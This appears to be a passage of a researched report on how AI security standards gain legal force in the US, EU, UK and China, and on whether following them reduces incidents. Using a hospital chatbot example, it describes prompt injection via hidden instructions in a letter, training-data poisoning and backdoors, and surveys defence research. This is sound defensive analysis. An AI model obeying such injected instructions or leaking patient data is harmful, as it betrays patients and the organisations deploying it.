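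| Legal defence | A law protects companies that follow a named framework | Ohio's data protection act | The company, when someone sues it |
| Evidence of reasonable care | A court compares the company's conduct with the document | A negligence claim | Either side |

### Contracts and negligence

If the contract for the hospital's triage chatbot requires Level 2 of AISVS 1.0 and the chatbot fails one of the requirements, the supplier is in breach. Depending on the terms, the hospital can demand a repair, withhold payment or claim damages. A promise to follow "the latest version" is riskier for the supplier, because it covers requirements that OWASP's volunteers haven't written yet. Both sides take a risk if the contract only requires "industry best practice", since a court would have to decide what that meant.

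Negligence law applies even without a promise. Suppose a hidden instruction in a referral letter makes the hospital's AI assistant leak a patient's diagnosis, and the patient sues. Broadly, she has to show that the hospital failed to take reasonable care and that this harmed her. Her lawyer could argue that the hospital should have known of the danger because OWASP has ranked prompt injection first in every edition of its LLM list. The hospital could respond with evidence that it followed each provision of EN 304 223.

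Neither document would settle the case. The classic American decision is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs without working radios missed the weather warnings and lost their coal barges in a storm. Most tug owners didn't supply radios either, but Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. A hospital that follows the usual standard can still be negligent if the standard is out of date, which is a real possibility with AI agents.

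The difference between "shall" and "should" also matters less in a negligence case. EN 304 223 only recommends independent security testing, but a jury might think that a careful supplier of medical software would have paid for it.

### What a false claim of compliance can cost

Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a false claim for payment owes the federal government three times the amount the government lost. It also owes a penalty for each claim, which in 2025 was between $14,308 and $28,619. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a manager who signs a statement without asking the engineers may still be liable.

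Suppose a supplier sells a chatbot to a federal hospital for $2 million, sends 24 monthly invoices, and falsely certifies that it tested the chatbot for prompt injection. If a court found that the government had lost the full $2 million, the supplier would owe $6 million plus at least $343,000 in penalties.

Companies usually settle. In March 2025 the defence contractor MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million. It had scored itself 104 out of 110 for following SP 800-171, NIST's guidance on protecting sensitive government information. A consultant later put the score at −142, and the company took almost a year to correct the score it had reported. In July 2025 the gene-sequencing company Illumina agreed to pay $9.8 million over allegations that it had sold agencies machines with vulnerable software while claiming to meet ISO and NIST standards. The Justice Department argued that such claims were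 false whether or not anyone had broken into the machines.

Employees can bring these cases themselves and usually keep 15% to 30% of the proceeds. An engineer who knows that nobody checked the training data therefore has a financial reason to report it.

A precise standard makes it easier to prove that a supplier's claim of compliance is false. A supplier's claim to "follow" SP 800-218A is hard to disprove, but a tester can check a claim to meet a particular AISVS requirement.

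### The federal attestation and its withdrawal

The largest American attempt to make secure development compulsory relied on attestation, a signed statement by the supplier. In September 2022 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets policy for federal agencies, issued memorandum M-22-18. It told agencies to obtain a statement from each software supplier confirming that the supplier followed NIST's guidance on secure development. Inside Government Contracts, a blog by the law firm Covington, explains that "software" included operating systems, cloud services and products containing software. A second memorandum, M-23-16, clarified that the producer of the finished product had to attest. If the producer couldn't, the agency had to ask OMB for an extension to keep using the product.

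The US cybersecurity agency CISA released the standard form on 11 March 2024 and based it on practices from the SSDF, according to CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form* (2024). The duty was still an internal rule for agencies. The law firm Wiley noted in *What Does CISA's Secure Software Development Form Mean for Contractors* that adding it to the wider purchasing process would require a federal acquisition rule, which regulators hadn't yet proposed.

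CISA's attestation form never covered the practices in SP 800-218A, which NIST published four months after CISA released the form. A company that sold a chatbot to an agency had to sign the form, because a chatbot is software, but it attested only to ordinary software development practices. It could therefore sign truthfully without ever having checked its training data for poisoning.

On 23 January 2026, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) withdrew both memoranda through M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*. OMB director Russell Vought wrote that the old process was "unproven and burdensome" and put compliance ahead of real investment in security. He also wrote that it kept agencies from developing requirements to suit their own needs and ignored insecure hardware.

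Agencies still have to keep an inventory of their software and hardware and set their own security policies. They may keep using the form, and may require suppliers by contract to provide a software bill of materials on request. For a cloud service, that list should describe the live system. M-26-05 also refers agencies to SP 800-218 "and associated appendices". It doesn't name SP 800-218A, which is a separate publication, but an agency can still require it by contract.

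SAFECode, one of the industry groups whose guides NIST drew on for the SSDF, disagreed that the form was a burden. Suppliers only had to state that they followed the selected practices, not write a document to prove it. SAFECode had complained that the form covered too little of the SSDF. It also valued having one set of requirements for the whole government. Without a common set, suppliers may have to prepare a different package for each agency, and agencies need scarce experts to write their own rules. SAFECode urged agencies to keep using the SSDF.

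SAFECode's argument about burden is the weaker one, because signing is easy for a company with a mature security programme, though harder for a start-up. Its argument about consistency is strong, because a chatbot supplier with customers in five agencies could now face five sets of questions, even though the policy was meant to reduce paperwork. OMB's point about hardware is fair, but OMB could have added hardware requirements without dropping the software ones.

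### The new contract clause for language models

Nine months later, the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the government's purchasing, released the final text of a clause setting common contract terms for large language models, effective from 19 October 2026. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", a departure from its own regulations that serves as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. Contracting officers may also add the clause to existing contracts.

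Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) describes the clause as aimed mainly at protecting government data. The clause applies when an agency buys a product, such as a chatbot or an agent, in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. It doesn't apply to a contractor that uses such a model only internally. The clause overrides the supplier's terms of service where they conflict.

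The contractor must report a material violation within 72 hours and use its best efforts to vet subcontractors. It must also show that it complies, partly through subcontractors' attestations. Federal AI purchasing therefore involves signed statements again, although they now concern GSA's clause and not the SSDF.

Will reports that the contractor also has seven days to tell the government about a material change that weakens the model's safeguards or makes its answers less accurate. This would help an agency whose chatbot runs on another company's hosted model. Contractors don't have to pass down the clause's rules on foreign control for fully open models, which publish their code and training data as well as their weights, but they do for open-weight models.

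### Sections 1512 and 1513 of the defence act

Congress has gone further for military AI in two sections of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025.

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (U.S. Congress, 2025) concerns the Pentagon's own practices and gave the department 180 days to adopt a policy covering threats such as prompt injection, model extraction, tampering and malicious model files. The policy must also address the adoption of "industry-recognized frameworks", but the section does not specify which ones. A report on how well the department's current practices work was due by 31 August 2026.

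Section 1513 would bind contractors. It orders the department to write a security framework for the AI it acquires, and then to amend its purchasing rules, or take similar action, so that contractors have to follow it. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) lists what the framework must cover:

- risks from staff, including insiders
- training in AI security
- supply chains, including data poisoning and counterfeit parts
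- tampering with AI systems
- theft or accidental exposure of AI systems or data
- continuous monitoring and incident reporting

The rules would apply to any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts such AI for the department. They would protect the model weights, source code, training data and details of the training methods. They are broader than SP 800-218A, which mostly leaves out deployment, and they directly address insider threats, which ISO/IEC 27090 covers weakly. Contractors would need to give the most capable systems protection similar to that of national security systems, the government's category for computers used in intelligence and military command.

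The framework must draw on NIST's SP 800 series as far as feasible, so SP 800-218A could become binding on some contractors. However, Congress didn't name SP 800-218A, and the series contains many other documents.

Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework or the contractor rules. It requires only an update to Congress within 180 days, which Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) calculates as 16 June 2026. Congress also told the department to build the framework on existing programmes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks whether defence contractors protect sensitive information. Crowell & Moring note that CMMC began with a provision in the fiscal 2020 defence act and was only finalised in autumn 2025.

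In July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the second phase of CMMC, which would have required outside assessors to confirm compliance from November. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, reports that more than half of respondents to the department's request for comments supported the pause. Smaller companies had complained about the cost. For now, the department enforces SP 800-171 through self-assessments and some government checks. The False Claims Act matters more now because often no outsider checks a contractor's score before the contractor submits it.

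The department appears not to have published the section 1513 framework or the contractor rules. The Washington Examiner's *Binders won't stop bullets* notes that the June deadline for the update has passed. Congress required the department to send the update only to its defence committees, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it arrived. The same is true of the August report under section 1512.

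A Pentagon instruction on using AI to write software took effect on 8 September 2026. According to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026), developers must treat AI-generated code as unverified, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to security or safety. Teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. The instruction helps secure AI-written software, but it isn't the framework for AI systems that Congress ordered.

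Section 1513 also directs the department to weigh the benefits of security against the drawbacks of slowing AI down. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, suspect that the department will favor speed, because a January 2026 strategy memo by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth prioritized it. They want Congress to keep asking for evidence that the department has taken the risks seriously. In October, senators from both parties introduced a bill that would create reporting requirements for large AI contractors, but *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes the accompanying guidance as voluntary.

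### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3 requires agencies to measure AI models' hacking ability and decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

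The programme is voluntary. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Agencies therefore cannot use section 3 as the legal basis for requiring a licence, but Congress could still create a licensing requirement, and agencies can still set conditions in the contracts they sign.

Even without a licensing system, the government can also put pressure on a company. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. It warns that the voluntary programme will have gaps if major developers decline to take part. The order doesn't require developers to follow SP 800-218A or any other security standard, so it doesn't change the status of those documents.

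### State laws

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to "large frontier developers", meaning companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Each must publish a framework describing, among other things, how it approaches incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" and how it protects the weights of unreleased models from theft and tampering, including by its own staff.

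SB 53 requires developers to comply with the framework they publish, though it doesn't name any standard or require them to adopt one. If a developer's framework says it stores its weights apart from its training data, as SP 800-218A recommends, that recommendation becomes a legal duty for the developer. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and the law also prohibits materially false statements about compliance. Developers therefore have a reason to promise little and word it loosely, although customers and journalists can read the frameworks and compare them across developers.

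Ohio's data protection act of 2018 offers companies a legal defence instead of imposing penalties. A company sued over a data breach can use the defence if it had a written security programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework. These frameworks include NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, SP 800-171, SP 800-53 and the ISO/IEC 27000 family. When the publisher revises a framework, the company has a year to conform to the new version.

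Ohio's list doesn't include SP 800-218A, the OWASP documents or EN 304 223. ISO/IEC 27090 is numbered as part of a listed family, but the act describes that family as covering information security management systems, so a court might not accept 27090 alone. A hospital that wants the protection should rely on ISO/IEC 27001 and add AI measures to it. The defence covers only claims that poor security led to a data breach, so it wouldn't help if an attacker's false corrections had taught the triage chatbot to send home a patient with a heart attack.

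A Texas AI law that took effect in January 2026 lets a company avoid liability if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's risk management profile for generative AI or a similar recognised framework. The law mostly concerns harmful uses of AI, such as intentional discrimination, so its value for security is limited.

Congress could override some of these laws. Basumallik and colleagues report that an attempt to do so was dropped from the defence act for fiscal 2026 shortly before it passed, and they wrote in July that the following year's act might revive it.

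### China's "recommended" standards

China labels its national standards GB if they are mandatory and GB/T if they are recommended. The main security standard for generative AI is GB/T 45654-2025, which *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), a standards shop's sales page, lists as "National Standard (Recommended)". In practice, however, the standard is closer to an entry requirement for public chatbots.

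In China, the Interim Measures for generative AI services, a regulation in force since August 2023, are binding. Providers whose public-facing services could shape opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The regulation is short, and the standards supply the detail. AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* reproduces the 2024 technical document on which GB/T 45654 is based. Under that document, providers were to assess themselves against its requirements when they filed and submit the report.

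The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) took effect on 1 November 2025 and states that it supports filing, registration, testing and evaluation. A provider might in theory satisfy the regulator in some other way, but it would have to persuade officials who already have the standard as a checklist.

Chinese officials test models themselves as well as relying on the provider's report. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials had put batches of questions to models from companies including Alibaba and ByteDance. By the end of 2024 the regulator had accepted filings for 302 services.

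GB/T 45654 is much more exact than EN 304 223 or prEN 18282:

| Subject | Requirement or test |
|---|---|
| Source of training data | Don't use it if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy" |
| Filtered training data | At least 96% of 4,000 or more items must pass a manual check |
| Model's answers | At least 90% must be free of 31 listed risks |
| Test questions | At least 2,000, updated every month |
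| Blocked keywords | At least 10,000, updated every week |

These figures concern content, not resistance to attack. A chatbot could pass every content test and still leak patient records after reading a hidden instruction. The 31 risks include incitement to overthrow the socialist system, discrimination, copyright infringement and unreliable medical information. Because of this focus on content, the translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology mostly chose "safety" for the Chinese word *anquan*, which can mean either safety or security.

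The standard does contain security requirements in the narrower sense. Providers must regularly inspect models for backdoors, monitor inputs for injection attacks, check their development software for vulnerabilities, and separate the training environment from the one that serves users. For labelled training data, the person who reviews a label can't be the one who wrote it, which makes it harder for one employee to poison the data. Providers must also have a procedure for reassessing the model after an important update. None of these requirements has a pass mark like the 90% for answers.

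Companies that have to follow the standard, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei Cloud, helped write it, as did a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The Georgetown translators doubt that the authorities can enforce its stricter measures, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly. A regulator can check a model's answers from outside, but it would have to inspect the company's records to find out whether anyone had looked for backdoors.

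The regulation covers only services for the public. A Chinese hospital that built an assistant for its own doctors wouldn't have to file it, although it could use GB/T 45654 as guidance. A triage chatbot open to patients would be a public service, and the standard requires medical information services to have protection that matches their risk.

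## Is there evidence that following these standards makes AI systems more secure?

There is some evidence, but almost all of it is indirect. A standard makes the hospital's assistant more secure only if it covers attacks people actually attempt and recommends measures that work against them. The hospital should then have fewer or less harmful incidents. Researchers have studied coverage and defences, with mixed results, but there appears to be no published study of whether organisations that follow SP 800-218A, ISO/IEC 27090, EN 304 223 or the OWASP documents have fewer incidents than those that don't.

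### Do the documents cover the right attacks?

In the most detailed audit, *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities*, Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues (2025) examined three other documents: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a risk toolkit from the ICO (Britain's data protection regulator) and ALTAI, the EU's self-assessment list for trustworthy AI. They chose these to cover global, national and regional approaches to AI compliance. They note that many organisations use such documents as security guides, although the ICO and the EU wrote theirs for other purposes.

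Five researchers read each document line by line and noted any recommendation that could weaken security if an organisation followed it as written. For example, the ICO toolkit suggests mapping data flows but doesn't require it, and NIST's framework uses the term "acceptable limits" without defining it. The researchers rated how likely and severe each concern was. Four industry experts then reviewed a selection of the concerns and marked each one as confirmed, plausible or rejected. There were 136 concerns in total.

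Madhavan and colleagues also calculated a "compliance-security gap" for each document, which they describe as the share of serious risks it leaves unaddressed. The formula doesn't measure that. It divides the concerns rated high or extremely high by all the concerns, and the published results don't match the paper's own counts:

| Document | Concerns | Rated high or extremely high | Share by these counts | Published "gap" |
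|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | 78 | 49 | 63% | 69% |
| ICO toolkit | 30 | 19 | 63% | 80% |
| ALTAI | 28 | 17 | 61% | 75% |

The paper's counts for the three documents are nearly equal, so there is no good reason to call the ICO toolkit the worst. Madhavan and colleagues repeated the 69% and 80% figures in the abstract of their July 2025 revision. The audit is more useful on causes. The largest group of concerns about NIST's framework, 32 of the 78, came from processes it leaves undefined. EN 304 223 has the same weakness where it asks for "proportionate" protection of model weights. But the study didn't include attacks on AI systems, so it can't show how much harm vague wording does.

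*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) is more directly relevant to the documents covered here. It scores 16 frameworks against 193 threats to systems in which several AI agents work together. A generative model drafted about 1,700 candidate threats, and a specialist in agents reviewed them before the team settled on the final list. For each threat, a framework scored 1 for minimal guidance, 2 for indirect guidance or 3 for a direct and specific remedy.

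OWASP's work on agents ranked first, scoring at least 2 on 65.3% of the threats. MITRE ATLAS reached 52.8%, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework 48.7%, and the lowest-ranked framework 6.2%. Even OWASP's work offered a direct remedy for only 14.5% of the threats. The ranking doesn't include SP 800-218A, ISO/IEC 27090 or EN 304 223, but it covers a forerunner of EN 304 223, the 2023 *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*. The guidelines did best on attacks on training data and didn't address checking trust between agents.

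The method partly explains the low scores. Nguyen and colleagues told the model to explain how each threat differed from those NIST had already documented, including in SP 800-218A, so a framework got little credit for covering well-known attacks. A language model can also invent plausible threats that no attacker has tried. The scores are a reasonable warning that older documents won't be enough for a team building agents, but they don't measure how well any framework protects a system.

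Catalogues of attacks have gaps too. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) names five attacks that ATLAS didn't list, including prompt stealing and property inference. In property inference, an attacker learns general facts about the training data, such as the share of a clinic's patients who had a certain disease.

All three studies compare documents with possible problems identified by experts or a model. OWASP sorted reports of real incidents for its 2026 LLM list, but it did this to rank risks, not to check whether a standard would have helped.

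### Do the recommended defences work?

The evidence favours defending against prompt injection by limiting what an agent can do rather than by trying to recognise hidden instructions. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five models in simulated tasks such as banking, travel and shopping. Some defences filtered what the agent read, some marked outside text as untrusted, and others constrained the agent's actions. Most either made the agent much less useful or left it insecure. Some, especially those that constrained the agent's actions, protected it even against attacks adapted to them.

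This suggests that the hospital should give more weight to provision 5.1.2-6 of EN 304 223, on limiting permissions, than to SP 800-218A's advice on cleaning inputs. Ma and colleagues didn't test either provision, and their designs impose tighter constraints than ordinary access rights do, but the principle is similar.

Attacks also succeeded much more often when the user left it to the agent to decide what to do. A doctor who tells the assistant to "deal with this letter" takes a bigger risk than one who tells it to book an echocardiogram for Tuesday. None of the standards' provisions on staff training covers this, but a hospital could easily add it to its own training.

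Ma and colleagues also found that tests with a fixed set of attacks often greatly overstate how well a defence works. Many of the best published results come from such tests. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026), for instance, reports on small models trained to resist injections in a simulated bank. The training cut the attack success rate from about 27% to between 1% and 6%, depending on the method. A supplier could truthfully quote such a figure, so the hospital should ask whether the testers adapted their attacks to the defence.

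Securing a model can also make it less useful, and a single test may not show this. In *Heads of Security* (2026), one defence helped a large open model complete slightly more tasks on one benchmark but nearly halved the number it completed on another. A hospital that adds such a defence to its assistant should check that the assistant can still summarise records and book visits.

Research on poisoning has similar results. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) describes a defence that cut the success of backdoor attacks to almost zero in tests, with little change in the model's accuracy. *SCOUT* (2025) reports that conventional defences have fundamental weaknesses against poisoned medical text. Its own defence did well, but the study left for future research how it would perform against attackers who adapt to it. According to *Phantom Transfer* (2026), poisoning can survive defences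 applied to the training data.

The data checks in PW.3.1 of SP 800-218A are therefore worth doing, but passing them doesn't prove that the data is clean. These findings are weaker evidence against matching every discharge letter to a patient record, because that check doesn't depend on recognising poisoned letters.

### Do organisations that follow a standard have fewer incidents?

Nobody seems to know whether following the AI standards makes systems more secure. ISO/IEC 27090 is less than two months old, and EN 304 223 is about a year old. SP 800-218A has been available since July 2024, but no register lists the companies that follow it. Researchers could count ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, but those mainly show how an organisation manages AI. The closest evidence comes from ordinary cybersecurity.

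Cyber Essentials is a British government scheme that certifies organisations with five basic controls: firewalls, secure configuration, user access control, malware protection and prompt security updates. Companies need the certificate to bid for some government contracts. In an October 2024 speech, published in the UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the cybersecurity minister, Feryal Clark, said that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make a claim on their insurance, and that the government could now "prove" the scheme works. CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024) repeats an earlier official figure of 80% fewer claims.

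The UK government also published an evaluation that it had commissioned from Pye Tait Consulting in July 2023. CyberSmart, which sells certification, quotes the evaluation, but much of what it quotes is opinion. For instance, 80% of those surveyed agreed that certification can reduce the cost of a common, unsophisticated attack. They may be right, but they are not the best judges of certification's value because they have paid for it.

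Studies of the controls themselves give the scheme some support. In a 2015 study, researchers picked 200 known software vulnerabilities at random and found that 137 would affect four imaginary companies. The five controls fully or partly dealt with 98.5% of those. Woods and Seymour (2023), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy*, explain why real protection is probably much lower. The study assumed that companies install updates on time, which many don't. It also sampled vulnerabilities at random, whereas real attackers choose the ones that suit them, and only about 5% are ever exploited.

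Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 45 real breaches from a security company's reports for *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls*, and marked each point where a control could have stopped the attacker. The five Cyber Essentials controls could have stopped most attacks at the start. Once an attacker was further inside, organisations often needed other controls as well, such as backups and monitoring. Real breaches are better evidence than imaginary companies, but the researchers already knew how each attack had unfolded when they assessed the controls. The sample also contains only breaches, so it can't show how often organisations with the same controls avoided a breach.

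The evidence on ISO/IEC 27001 is thinner. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the software company SolarWinds held ISO/IEC 27001 certification and another security attestation the whole time attackers had compromised its build pipeline. This single case shows that a certified company can have a serious breach, but not whether such breaches are less common among certified companies.

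*Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity* (2025) compared organisations before and after they adopted a new way of managing security. Incidents at four financial organisations fell by only 4% to 9%. The study attributes this to the strong security they already had, partly because of obligations such as ISO/IEC 27001. That is plausible, but banks also attract more attackers than most companies do, and some may be harder to stop.

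### Why certified organisations may have been safer anyway

Organisations choose whether to get certified, and those that do probably differ from the rest. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that about 31,000 organisations held Cyber Essentials certificates in February 2024, or about 0.6% of the more than 5 million that could have.

A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the certificate has no effect, and careful companies have a 1% chance of making a claim each year while careless ones have a 10% chance. If 90% of certified companies are careful but only 20% of uncertified ones are, 1.9% of certified companies and 8.2% of uncertified ones would claim each year. Certified companies would then be 77% less likely to claim.

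The insurance data may be distorted in another way. CyberSmart notes that certification often comes with insurance, in many cases free. Companies that received a policy this way may not claim because they forget they have it, while those that bought their own may have done so because they expected trouble. One study that Woods and Seymour reviewed found that revenue was the best predictor of claims, so the comparison would also be misleading if certified policyholders were mostly small firms. The 92% figure is therefore weak evidence of how much the certificate helps, even though the five controls very likely do some good.

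Woods and Seymour report that organisations using multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, paid the ransom in 69% of ransomware cases, compared with 81% for those without it. A login check doesn't help restore files, so it is more likely that organisations using it are better run in other ways, including in how they recover from attacks. Bias can also make security measures look less effective than they are, because financial firms have many incidents despite investing heavily in security.

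*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* reviews 18 studies of real organisations, 11 of them from industry. It found that the most effective measures were reducing the number of exposed systems and installing updates quickly. Microsoft found that multi-factor authentication cut the risk to individual accounts by 99%, but when the insurance broker Marsh compared eleven controls across whole organisations, multi-factor authentication was linked to the smallest reduction in claims. The review suggests inconsistent roll-out as one explanation for the difference, and concludes that how an organisation implements a control matters more than whether it has the control.

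If the same is true of AI, checking off the 49 "shall" provisions of EN 304 223 will by itself predict little about a system's security. A hospital that limits its AI assistant's permissions on paper but grants exceptions whenever a department complains would meet the same provision as one that enforces the limits.

### What would a better study look like?

Researchers would need comparable incident reports that describe the AI system, the attack, the harm, and the standard and version the organisation followed. They would also need to know how many similar systems had no incident. Woods and Seymour want governments to publish more data of this kind, and see a 2022 US law on reporting cyber incidents as an opportunity.

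With such data, researchers could pair hospitals with similar sizes, assistants and security budgets, where only one of each pair follows the standard. Matching can't remove differences that nobody has measured, such as how seriously managers take security, but choosing at random which hospitals get help to meet the standard would. If a health ministry offered to help 200 hospitals meet Level 2 of AISVS but had staff for only 100 in the first year, it could pick the first 100 at random and compare them with those still waiting.

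Serious incidents may be too rare for a trial of that size. If 5% of hospitals had one each year and the standard halved that rate, researchers would need about 900 hospitals in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference in a year, at the usual 5% significance level. With 200 hospitals, they would have to measure a more frequent outcome, such as how often testers can hijack the assistant.

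The testers would attack every assistant before the first group adopts the standard and again afterwards, without knowing which hospitals are in which group. They should spend the same time on each assistant and adapt their attacks to its defences, because a fixed set of attacks would overstate the standard's benefit. They should also check how many ordinary tasks each assistant can still complete. The waiting hospitals are essential because a supplier might update the underlying model between rounds and make every assistant harder to hijack, whether or not the hospital adopted the standard.
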